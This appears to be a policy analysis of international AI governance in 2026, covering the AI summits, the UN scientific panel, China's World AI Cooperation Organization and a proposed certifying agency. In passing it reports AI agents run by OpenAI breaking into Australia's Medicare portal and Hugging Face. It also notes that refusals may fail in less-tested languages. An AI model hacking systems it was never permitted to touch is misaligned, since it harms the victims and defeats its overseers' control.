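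Neither text restricts what anyone trains or releases, or how fast. Trump and Bessent both want the channel, but they also want to win the race. The day after Shenzhen, Trump said the two countries could build safeguards together, then added, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

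The channel could make racing slightly worse. A frank incident report reveals something about a country's capability, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, learning that a rival is close behind can push a state to cut corners on safety when no agreement binds either side. The effect is probably small, because each country can already study the other's public models. Sharing test methods looks safer, since *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that such help does the most good between bitter rivals.

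The channel could reduce the risk of a war that starts by mistake, which none of the race models includes. That would make it worth having even if it never slowed any training run. It does less against misuse, because a criminal who runs a downloaded Chinese model reports to nobody, although the two governments could still use the channel to warn each other about such people.

Countries outside the arrangement don't benefit from it directly, but the naval precedent suggests that they may not stay outside forever. Britain signed an incidents-at-sea agreement with the Soviet Union in 1986, and several other NATO members followed. In 2014, 42 years after the first two-country agreement, 21 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea.

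## The AI summits and the United Nations panel and dialogue

The two main places for countries outside the American–Chinese channel to discuss frontier AI are the AI summits, which Britain began in 2023, and the United Nations, which now has a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue open to all 193 members. Neither the summits nor the UN bodies can make binding rules. The number of states endorsing the summit texts has varied a lot, so comparing the texts gives a rough test of whether safety promises get weaker as more states join.

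### Four summits

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | Notable absences | Most specific safety promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Russia and most developing countries | A smaller group of governments and companies will test new models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, and ministers from a wider group of 27 | China | 16 companies won't deploy a system whose risks they can't keep within set limits |
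| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain | None that was new |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No leading AI power | Companies will share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages |

The Bletchley Declaration's signatories made a modest commitment to identify shared risks and study them together, and accepted that national policies might differ, as Computer Weekly reported. A smaller group went further. Governments from the G7 (seven rich democracies) and the EU, with Australia, South Korea and Singapore, agreed on a testing regime with companies including OpenAI, according to Prothom Alo. China signed the declaration but wasn't part of the testing deal. Britain and the United States set up government institutes to do the testing, and in 2024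 the institutes jointly examined a new version of Anthropic's Claude before its release.

In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU backed a network of such institutes, SecurityWeek reported. The wider group of ministers promised to work out, by the next summit, the capability thresholds at which a model would pose severe risks. That summit, in Paris, did not produce any thresholds.

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to promote €109 billion of planned investment. Chesterman (2026) reports in *Architecture Without an Architect* that many attendees found it closer to a trade show than a forum on managing AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, for almost opposite reasons. Vice-President J. D. Vance warned against regulation that would hold the technology back, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly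 deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The British government objected that the text was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete obligations. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres welcomed the first summit in the global South and argued that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027.

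### Did more signatures mean weaker promises?

The strongest promises in the table date from the two smallest summits, which suggests that including more countries weakened the promises. But Donald Trump took office between Seoul and Paris, and his government would probably have resisted a strong text at a meeting of any size. The hosts' priorities also differed, as Britain wanted to talk about catastrophic risk and India about development.

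Comparing groups at the same summit removes those differences. At Bletchley, 28 countries signed a general declaration, and a smaller group made the testing deal on the same days with the same host. This is decent evidence that small groups can promise more. It doesn't prove that adding countries weakens promises, because the states in the smaller group were already willing to do more.

### What companies did with the Seoul promise

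The Seoul promise is the only one from the summit series in which companies agreed to hold back a product. Sixteen firms, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed to explain what level of risk they considered intolerable and not to deploy a system they couldn't keep below it (The Daily Tribune, *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*). They had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks.

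Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 signatories with published safety policies. Three of them had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the promise may have encouraged the other nine. The eight without a policy included the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), which makes GLM 5.2. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, wasn't a signatory.

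In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and no one was responsible for deciding who was right.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is harder to judge. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company with a rival close behind, but it lets each company set its own limits, so whether the change breaks the promise depends on where Anthropic sets them. For example, a company that considers a 10% chance of disaster intolerable has to hold back a system with a 15% chance. If it raises its limit to 20%, it can release the same system and still comply.

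### The United Nations panel

The UN's case for doing more began with a 2024 count by an advisory body that Secretary-General Guterres had set up. The body looked at seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that seven states had joined all seven and 118 had joined none. The number that joined all seven means little, because one initiative was a statement by G7 ministers that only the seven G7 countries could join. The 118 is more informative, but most of the initiatives were non-binding, so joining them gave a state little power.

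States left out of drafting AI rules can still end up subject to them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes critics' worry that European AI law will become a model for countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce it. Many of these countries are also writing their own policies. By July 2025, 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies. The African Union's strategy has its own list of risks, including electronic waste, strain on water supplies and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

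In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI without a vote, according to the record of its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Choosing the panel's 40 members was more contentious. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the experts Guterres had recommended. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 UN member states didn't vote.

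The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Ukraine's narrower objection concerned a Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, serve three-year terms as individuals. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns that safeguards can't keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

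The report covers seven areas, from economics to child safety, and security shares one of them with environmental effects. The panel was still blunt, warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users" (quoted in UNRIC, *From AI to 'killer robots'*, 2026). *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) notes that in September, after the attack on Hugging Face, the panel described current safeguards as "unravelling". Unlike delegates to the biological weapons talks, the panel's members can publish a warning without every government's agreement.

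### What governments put first in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

Before the meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

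This suggests that a forum run by governments will give more attention to sharing AI than one run by companies, academics or campaigners would. Guterres's announcements in Geneva fit that pattern. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists a fund for AI, a network for capacity-building, a pledge on child safety and an initiative on environmental transparency. None of these deals with how fast anyone trains a frontier model. Still, Guterres named safety as the first of his four priorities in his opening speech.

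The consultation can't show that including poorer countries changed the agenda, because the reported result compares governments with everyone else, not poor governments with rich ones. Suppose 75 poor and 25 rich governments replied, and 60 of the 100 put capacity-building first. If all 60 were poor, inviting the poorer governments changed the ranking. If 45 were poor and 15 were rich, which is 60% of each group, it didn't. The people and organisations that write to the UN about AI also aren't a random sample. And a government that puts capacity-building first may put safety a close second.

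Capacity-building can also improve safety. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* cites an estimate from the World Development Report 2026 that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Even Australia, which is well equipped by comparison, missed the break-in at its Medicare portal. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the panel, says models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles (UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*). A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that its developer barely tested, so funding local testing could reduce misuse everywhere.

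### Appeals from New York, Paris and Bridgetown

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway launched an appeal during the UN General Assembly's opening week. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission made three requests:

1. Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
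2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds.

By November, 32 states had joined the appeal. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He and his Norwegian partner in the appeal chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the appeal isn't binding and doesn't define the thresholds. Ministers in Seoul had promised to work on thresholds more than two years earlier.

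The appeal is a good reason to doubt that developing countries are the ones who weaken safety texts. It goes much further than the declarations in Paris and New Delhi, and Kenya and South Africa signed it at the launch, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not. The summits may therefore have weakened their declarations more by trying to keep the two leading powers involved than by admitting dozens of smaller states. The comparison is limited because few of the signatories have a frontier developer of their own, so mandatory testing would place very little burden on the rest.

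In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre reports. Other leaders proposed many competing ideas. Regroup Playbook lists global principles (Britain), a UN convention (Türkiye) and a framework convention (Singapore), among others.

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron brought together a smaller group that included several developers. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety, described in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers promise to disclose known risks, to let qualified outside experts evaluate their systems, and to have a way to shut those systems down. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders, and plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories will also study a mechanism for cooperating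 on serious incidents.

By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (dpa-AFX, 2026). Macron wants to make acceptance of the principles a condition of market access. The Seoul promise had no such penalty. Macron's condition would work only if enough large markets took part, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's model.

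Guterres made his own appeal that day in Bridgetown, at an AI safety summit the UN held with Barbados. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him asking states to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework within the next year, backed by independent oversight. The summit's call was only for states to begin discussions. The framework is meant to help countries build their own safety systems, using comparable tests and common terms. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that it would not be a treaty or a regulation. The summit didn't cover military AI.

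Guterres also hopes for initial pledges of about $3 billion for a capacity-building fund. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the hosts name no donors in their statement, and there is no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue both the fund and the framework.

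### Why give every state a seat

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, used a practical example to argue for universal forums. She thinks that if an AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados, the laboratory that made it should pay. Small states often have no say in the rules that would decide such a case, and the American–Chinese incident channel doesn't cover them.

States may also accept rules more readily if most of them helped write them. Regroup Playbook considers universal membership and legitimacy in the global South the UN's main advantages, but doesn't expect them to last indefinitely while rival blocs compete for control. One possible competitor is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is promoting from Shanghai. Legitimacy doesn't guarantee compliance, though. The Soviet Union ran its secret biological weapons programme despite having joined the Biological Weapons Convention,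 to which almost every state belongs.

As the technology gets cheaper, more of the 118 states that the advisory body counted will be able to supply dangerous capabilities, so wide membership will matter more for preventing misuse. The nuclear treaty's history is a reason to include those states early.

Universal forums could also provide earlier warning. Suppose a fault in a widely used model causes trouble in 40 countries, and each has only a 10% chance of noticing. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is more than 98%, compared with 19% if only two countries are looking. Having more countries looking helps only if the country that notices has somewhere to report the fault and enough expertise for others to believe the report.

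### What a seat can't do

The UN process is slow even when it goes well. The advisory body reported in September 2024, and the panel it recommended published its first findings 22 months later. If open-weight models stayed about four months behind the frontier, that would be more than five times as long as a dangerous capability would take to go from the best closed model to a free download.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. This would probably change large developers' behavior sooner, but it depends on both governments choosing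 to act, and one of them has spent the past year promising not to restrict its companies.

Chesterman thinks the deeper problem is that nobody with power over frontier AI has enough reason to share that power. A few companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. Governments still control markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, but they want different things. He also observes that major international institutions have usually followed a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War. The incidents of 2026 have led to several declarations but no institution so far.

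### Access and dependence

Critics also object to what the UN would share. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) accuses the UN of deepening countries' dependence on large technology companies. The panel warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services could lose practical control over them. Yet it proposed a global fund that might depend on donations of computing, models and training from the same companies. McNeil points out that a country could build its own data centre through a local firm and still run it on Nvidia chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models.

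The companies have a commercial interest in this kind of inclusion. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that it also needed to spread faster in the global South.

Dependence has a safety advantage, however, because the supplier can still cut off a user who breaks the rules. McNeil would prefer reforms that redistribute control over computing and other resources, which would give poorer states more independence but weaken that safeguard. The proposed fund would probably do little to reduce racing either way, because most of the countries it is meant for aren't racing.

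Mottley wants her government to be able to turn off any AI it buys, as a condition of purchase. That would protect Barbados from a product that misbehaves, even if the supplier refuses to withdraw it. It would not protect a country from an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI was running that agent for its own research, and Australia had never bought it.

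## The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai, for governments that want both a say in AI's rules and access to the technology. China describes it as open to any sovereign state. China is the only member whose companies train models close to the frontier.

### From an initiative to a treaty

The idea goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. The initiative declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold other countries back, a clear reference to American chip controls. It also supported testing AI systems according to their risk and discussing an international AI body within the United Nations.

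Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at an AI conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the United States published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*. China released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The text, in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Unlike the body in the 2023 initiative, WAICO would be outside the United Nations, though China says it will support the UN's work.

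No country had formally announced that it would join the organization until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement that day, and UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony.

### Who joined

China appears to have been one of the 29, though press reports left some doubt. Gokce (2026), for example, writes that China's foreign minister "and representatives from the 29 countries" signed, which could make 30. The Russian agency Tatar-inform counts Russia, China and 27 others, and the full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* also includes China. Supercar Blondie is an entertainment site, but its list matches the regional totals that Stan gives.

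| When they signed | Countries |
|---|---|
| 16 July, Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
| 16 July, Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| 16 July, Europe and Latin America | Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia, Venezuela |
| 30 and 31 July | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam |

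The later names come from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) and from Sputnik, a Russian state agency. By November there were 38 signatories.

The United States stayed out, and The Business Times' *Waico* points out that no other G7 country or EU member was among the 29. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains under Pax Silica. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists all ten signatories, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and none of them is in the table above. Still, WAICO includes more than China's allies, since Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa all have close ties with Western countries.

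It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and China was the first of the 38 to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

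### What members have agreed to

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation with China as depositary, the state that keeps the treaty and receives other governments' notices of acceptance. A Xinhua report of 19 July says the text covers WAICO's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. It also lists what the organisation will work on:

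1. Helping countries build AI skills and capacity, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. This has priority.
2. Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, with industrial projects and open-source software.
3. Supporting the UN's role and working towards what China calls a fair system of global governance.

According to official summaries, the organisation's members are equal and decide by consultation. The summaries leave out most of what determines who controls it, including whether each member has one vote, whether China has a veto and who funds it. They also omit how later applicants can join and how members can leave.

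The voting rule matters a great deal because it can let one country block decisions. When the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, also founded by China, opened in Beijing in 2016, China held about 26% of the votes and the most important decisions needed 75%, so China could block them alone. Britain, France, Germany and Italy were still among the 56 other founding members, so having a Chinese founder didn't put them off. But the bank had money to lend, whereas WAICO hasn't announced a budget.

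The summaries contain equally little on safety. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the promotion of safe and ethical AI among the objectives. But none of the summaries mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or admit inspectors, though a summary could omit one. However, Xinhua promises that joining will bring no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development, and a government that advertises membership this way probably hasn't provided for inspectors.

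### An open door among clubs

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), compares the proposed body with 14 other AI governance arrangements. The draft dates from June, before anyone had signed, so it codes WAICO from China's stated plans. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

For each arrangement they record who can join, on a breadth scale from 0 (a small club) to 1 (every state). They also give 0, 0.5 or 1 for how much its founding text emphasises each of several principles, and combine five of these scores:

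orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

| Group | Arrangements | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | WAICO, the 2023 initiative | +1.5 to +2 | 1 |
| United Nations | The dialogue and panel, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | 0 to +1 | 1 |
| Regional and developing-country | BRICS statement, African Union strategy, ASEAN guide | 0 to +2 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
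| Western-led | EU AI Act, Council of Europe convention, G7 Hiroshima process, OECD principles, Global Partnership on AI, network of AI safety institutes, Bletchley and Seoul summits | −2 to −0.5 | 0.25 to 0.60 |

The Western-led bodies focus on risk and rights, and several admit only states that share certain values. WAICO is designed to put development first and to admit states without a values test. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing multilateral body combines these features. This gap exists, since none of the eight Western-led arrangements makes development a central goal, while six of the other seven do.

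How distinctive WAICO is depends on small differences in the scores. The formula adds the scores for three principles and subtracts the scores for two, so a text that fully emphasised all five would score +1. UNESCO's text scores +1 and WAICO's scores +2. A single principle could account for this one-point difference, for example if human rights scored 1 in UNESCO's text and 0 in WAICO's. Guey and colleagues also did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores.

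They also made three predictions. The first was that most members would be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, and most signatories are. The second, that WAICO would set no political condition for joining, looks right so far. The third was that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. But all three predictions would also have come true if China had founded WAICO purely to gain influence, so they are weak evidence of China's motives.

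### Access, influence or both

The evidence that WAICO will widen access is mostly promises. As of early December, it had announced no fund, computing allocation or training programme, and its results could not yet be measured in people trained or projects built. The need is clear, though, and the priority WAICO gives to capacity-building matches what governments put first in the UN's consultation.

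China, by contrast, has already gained a treaty organisation on its own soil. Guterres also called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The day after the signing, Xi used the same conference to attack the overuse of national security as a reason for restrictions, which The Business Times reads as a rebuke to Washington.

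China also has a commercial motive, because it has the most to sell of any WAICO member and so benefits when buyers are matched with suppliers. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) presents the agreement as one result of a conference that also produced business deals. One test will be whether a Kenyan ministry can spend WAICO money on a French or American model. If it can buy only Chinese products, the fund is partly an export subsidy.

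The World AI Cooperation Organization will probably both serve China's interests and benefit other countries. Atoms for Peace served American influence and American reactor makers, but it also helped hospitals get isotopes.

Members have said little about why they joined. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Vesti reports that a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman described AI as another area of cooperation with Beijing. Russia and Iran also have an obvious reason to join, because American rules bar them from buying the best chips.

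Other countries give up very little by joining. Xinhua says that members remain free to work with anyone else, so a government can sign in Shanghai and still buy from Microsoft. The incentive to join has since grown for Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, three of the five countries that the US chip rule singled out in November.

### What it could change about racing

WAICO can't do much to slow the frontier race, because China is its only member that is a leading competitor. The other members have no frontier training runs to limit. If China accepted limits only through WAICO, its companies would fall further behind American ones.

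Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, fear the opposite, that China will use WAICO to slow the leader while China catches up. They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the section making this argument. That doesn't make the argument wrong. Its weakness is that rules agreed in Shanghai wouldn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic, except perhaps when they sell to member countries.

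Sharing computing power might slightly reduce China's own capacity. If China divided 1% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in the Institute for Progress's estimate equally among the other 37 signatories, each would get about 1,240, or roughly 60% as many chips as DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. That would be a huge gift to Lesotho and would barely affect the race between China and the United States. But China is short of chips, so it is unlikely to make such a gift, and it would give up less by offering software and training.

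WAICO could affect racing mainly by weakening other countries' rules. Macron's plan to make safety principles a condition of market access would be less effective if a large group of countries bought AI without that condition. In the earlier 20-state example, the trade penalty works once 15 states impose it. If six states agreed to trade with everyone, at most 14 could impose the penalty, and it would reach only 7, which is no more than the cost of joining. The summaries of the agreement mention no commitment by WAICO's members to act this way, but a promise of few constraints could attract companies that want to avoid testing.

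### Sharing without safety duties

Dodge and Hochberg make a better argument when they compare WAICO with Atoms for Peace. Some of the nuclear assistance given under Atoms for Peace ended up in weapons programmes, and they expect WAICO to spread AI in the same way. Atoms for Peace eventually included inspectors. As far as the summaries show, WAICO has no inspectors and no test of a member's conduct. Sudan signed in the same month that the United States demanded chemical weapons inspections there.

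How much misuse WAICO would add depends on what it shares. Anyone can already download a Chinese open-weight model, so giving one to members would add almost nothing. Computing power and expert help could add more, because many people who can get a model can't adapt it or run it at scale. Training members would also produce defenders, however. If training doubled the number of groups able to mount an attack but halved the share of attacks that succeed, the harm would stay the same. Courses on protecting hospitals would reduce harm overall, while courses on finding software flaws might increase it.

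A hosted service would be safer than a download because the supplier could cut off access, but WAICO has stated a preference for open source. The most useful safety duty would therefore be for China to test its companies' open-weight models for dangerous capabilities before release. That would protect people everywhere, including in countries that never joined.

Kenya and South Africa, which signed Finland and Norway's appeal for mandatory testing, are well placed to ask for it.

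## A proposed agency that certifies countries' AI rules

Judging by its published summaries, WAICO doesn't test how its members regulate AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would. It would set minimum safety standards and certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting them. Certified countries would restrict AI trade with uncertified countries. The IAIO hasn't been set up, but the aviation and financial bodies it is modelled on have been running for decades.

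The IAIO would certify countries rather than developers, mainly to keep foreign inspectors out of laboratories. Each national regulator would examine the developers on its territory, and the IAIO would examine the regulator. Anyone who studies a frontier model closely enough to judge its safety may also learn how to build one, so the leading states are unlikely to allow foreign officials that access.

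### What a country would have to do

The standards could require each country to license three things:

- **Models** trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ operations. The developer would send its plans to the regulator before training began.
- **Companies** that train large models. They would have to show good security and a record of following the rules.
- **Data centres** above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. They could not serve unlicensed developers, and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

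The licence covers development as well as release, so it would probably have applied to the internal OpenAI models behind the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins.

Under the example thresholds, a developer could train a model that needs a licence in a data centre slightly too small to need its own licence. At 40% of their top speed for standard 16-bit training, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month. The United States set its November threshold for rented computing a little lower, at about 750 H100s.

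### From audit to loss of certification

Corvia is an imaginary country with two companies that train large models. Trager and colleagues don't specify a warning period, so the one below follows the practice of existing bodies.

1. Corvia passes the licensing laws. IAIO auditors check the laws, and also whether the regulator has the staff and powers to apply them. Corvia gets its certificate.
2. Its companies sell AI services to other certified countries and buy chips from them.
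3. A new government wants faster growth and halves the regulator's staff. One company releases a model without the required tests, and the regulator does nothing.
4. The next audit finds good laws that nobody applies. The IAIO gives Corvia a year to put this right and offers help.
5. Corvia misses the deadline and loses its certificate. Other members' own laws now block Corvian AI and goods made with it, and may also block chip exports to Corvia.
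6. A friendly neighbour would like to go on buying. Under a stricter version of the scheme, it would lose its own certificate for doing so.

Whether Corvia complies depends on how much of its export market has joined the scheme. Suppose weak rules save its industry $500 million a year, and the industry earns a 10% profit on $10 billion of AI exports. If certified countries buy 30% of those exports, Corvia loses $300 million in profit and keeps its weak rules. If they buy 70%, it loses $700 million and has a reason to comply. The break-even point is 50%, so this penalty, like the trade penalties in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, works only once enough of the market has joined.

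The stricter version is meant to help with this. Trager and colleagues argue that enforcement would become the default, and that states would have to make a political effort to avoid it. They concede that this version would be harder to launch and might unravel if a key market left.

Border checks are a weaker part of the plan. Officials can turn away an aeroplane when it lands, but a model can arrive as a file. If a car company uses a downloaded Corvian model to design an engine, nothing in the car reveals it. The proposal points to timber certification, in which auditors follow wood from forest to shop, and to techniques for marking digital goods. These could work for a chatbot sold under its own name, but they would be close to useless for AI used in making an ordinary product.

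### What a common minimum does to a race

Trager and colleagues expect domestic rules to stop companies within a country from undercutting one another on safety. But countries could still compete by weakening their rules, which the international minimum is meant to prevent.

Armstrong and colleagues' race model illustrates what such a minimum could achieve. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. If a rule holds both teams to at least 0.6, the second team can't go below that, so the leader can raise its own safety to just under 0.8, the minimum plus its lead, and still be certain to win.

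If the rule binds only the leader, however, the second team can drop to just under 0.4 and overtake it, so no leader would stay in the scheme for long. The rule's effect on racing therefore depends on whether it covers the closest rival. Adding 150 countries with no frontier developers wouldn't compensate for leaving that rival out.

### Other designs for an AI institution

The IAIO is one of several kinds of body that scholars have proposed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups the possible functions into four models.

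| Body | Main work | Precedent | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Finds expert agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN's climate panel | Political pressure and thin science |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Sets standards, helps states apply them and perhaps monitors compliance | The aviation, nuclear and anti-money-laundering bodies | Getting states to join and keeping standards current |
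| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gives more countries access to advanced AI | Vaccine partnerships | Dual-use technology and poor infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Does joint safety research | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to models and drawing researchers away from companies |

The UN's scientific panel now does much of the commission's work, and the IAIO is a version of the governance organization. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos divide institutions more finely, into seven models. They separate coordinating regulation from enforcing restrictions, and add political norm-setting and emergency response to the functions listed in the table. The IAIO would both coordinate and enforce, which few existing arrangements do. The International Organization for Standardization has published more than 24,500 standards but can't punish anyone for ignoring them.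 The United States enforces its chip controls, but most of the affected countries had no part in writing them.

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed a more intrusive body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect AI systems itself and restrict their deployment. Trager and colleagues object that such a body would refer violations to the UN Security Council, where the process is slow and political. Under their scheme, countries would impose penalties through their own trade laws, which no permanent member of the Council can veto.

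### What aviation audits achieve

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the closest working model for the proposed agency. It audits how its 193 member states oversee their airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It can't ground an aircraft, but national regulators can act on its findings.

Thailand shows how this works. In 2015, ICAO auditors found that Thai officials had licensed airlines without checking them properly. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand set up a new regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore the top rating until 2025.

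Trager and colleagues also cite the worldwide number of aviation accidents, which fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and training may account for most of this improvement. ICAO did not begin compulsory audits of every member until 1999.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a less flattering precedent. The FAA, one of the most respected regulators in the world, let Boeing do much of the certification of its own aircraft. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An audit of a country's laws and staff can miss that its regulator trusts a powerful company too much. This is the most worrying failure in AI, where a few developers know far more than any official. Other countries could still protect themselves, as China did when it grounded the aircraft two days before the United States.

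### What financial blacklists achieve

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets 40 standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It puts countries with serious failings on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". Banks then treat those countries as riskier, often without a government order.

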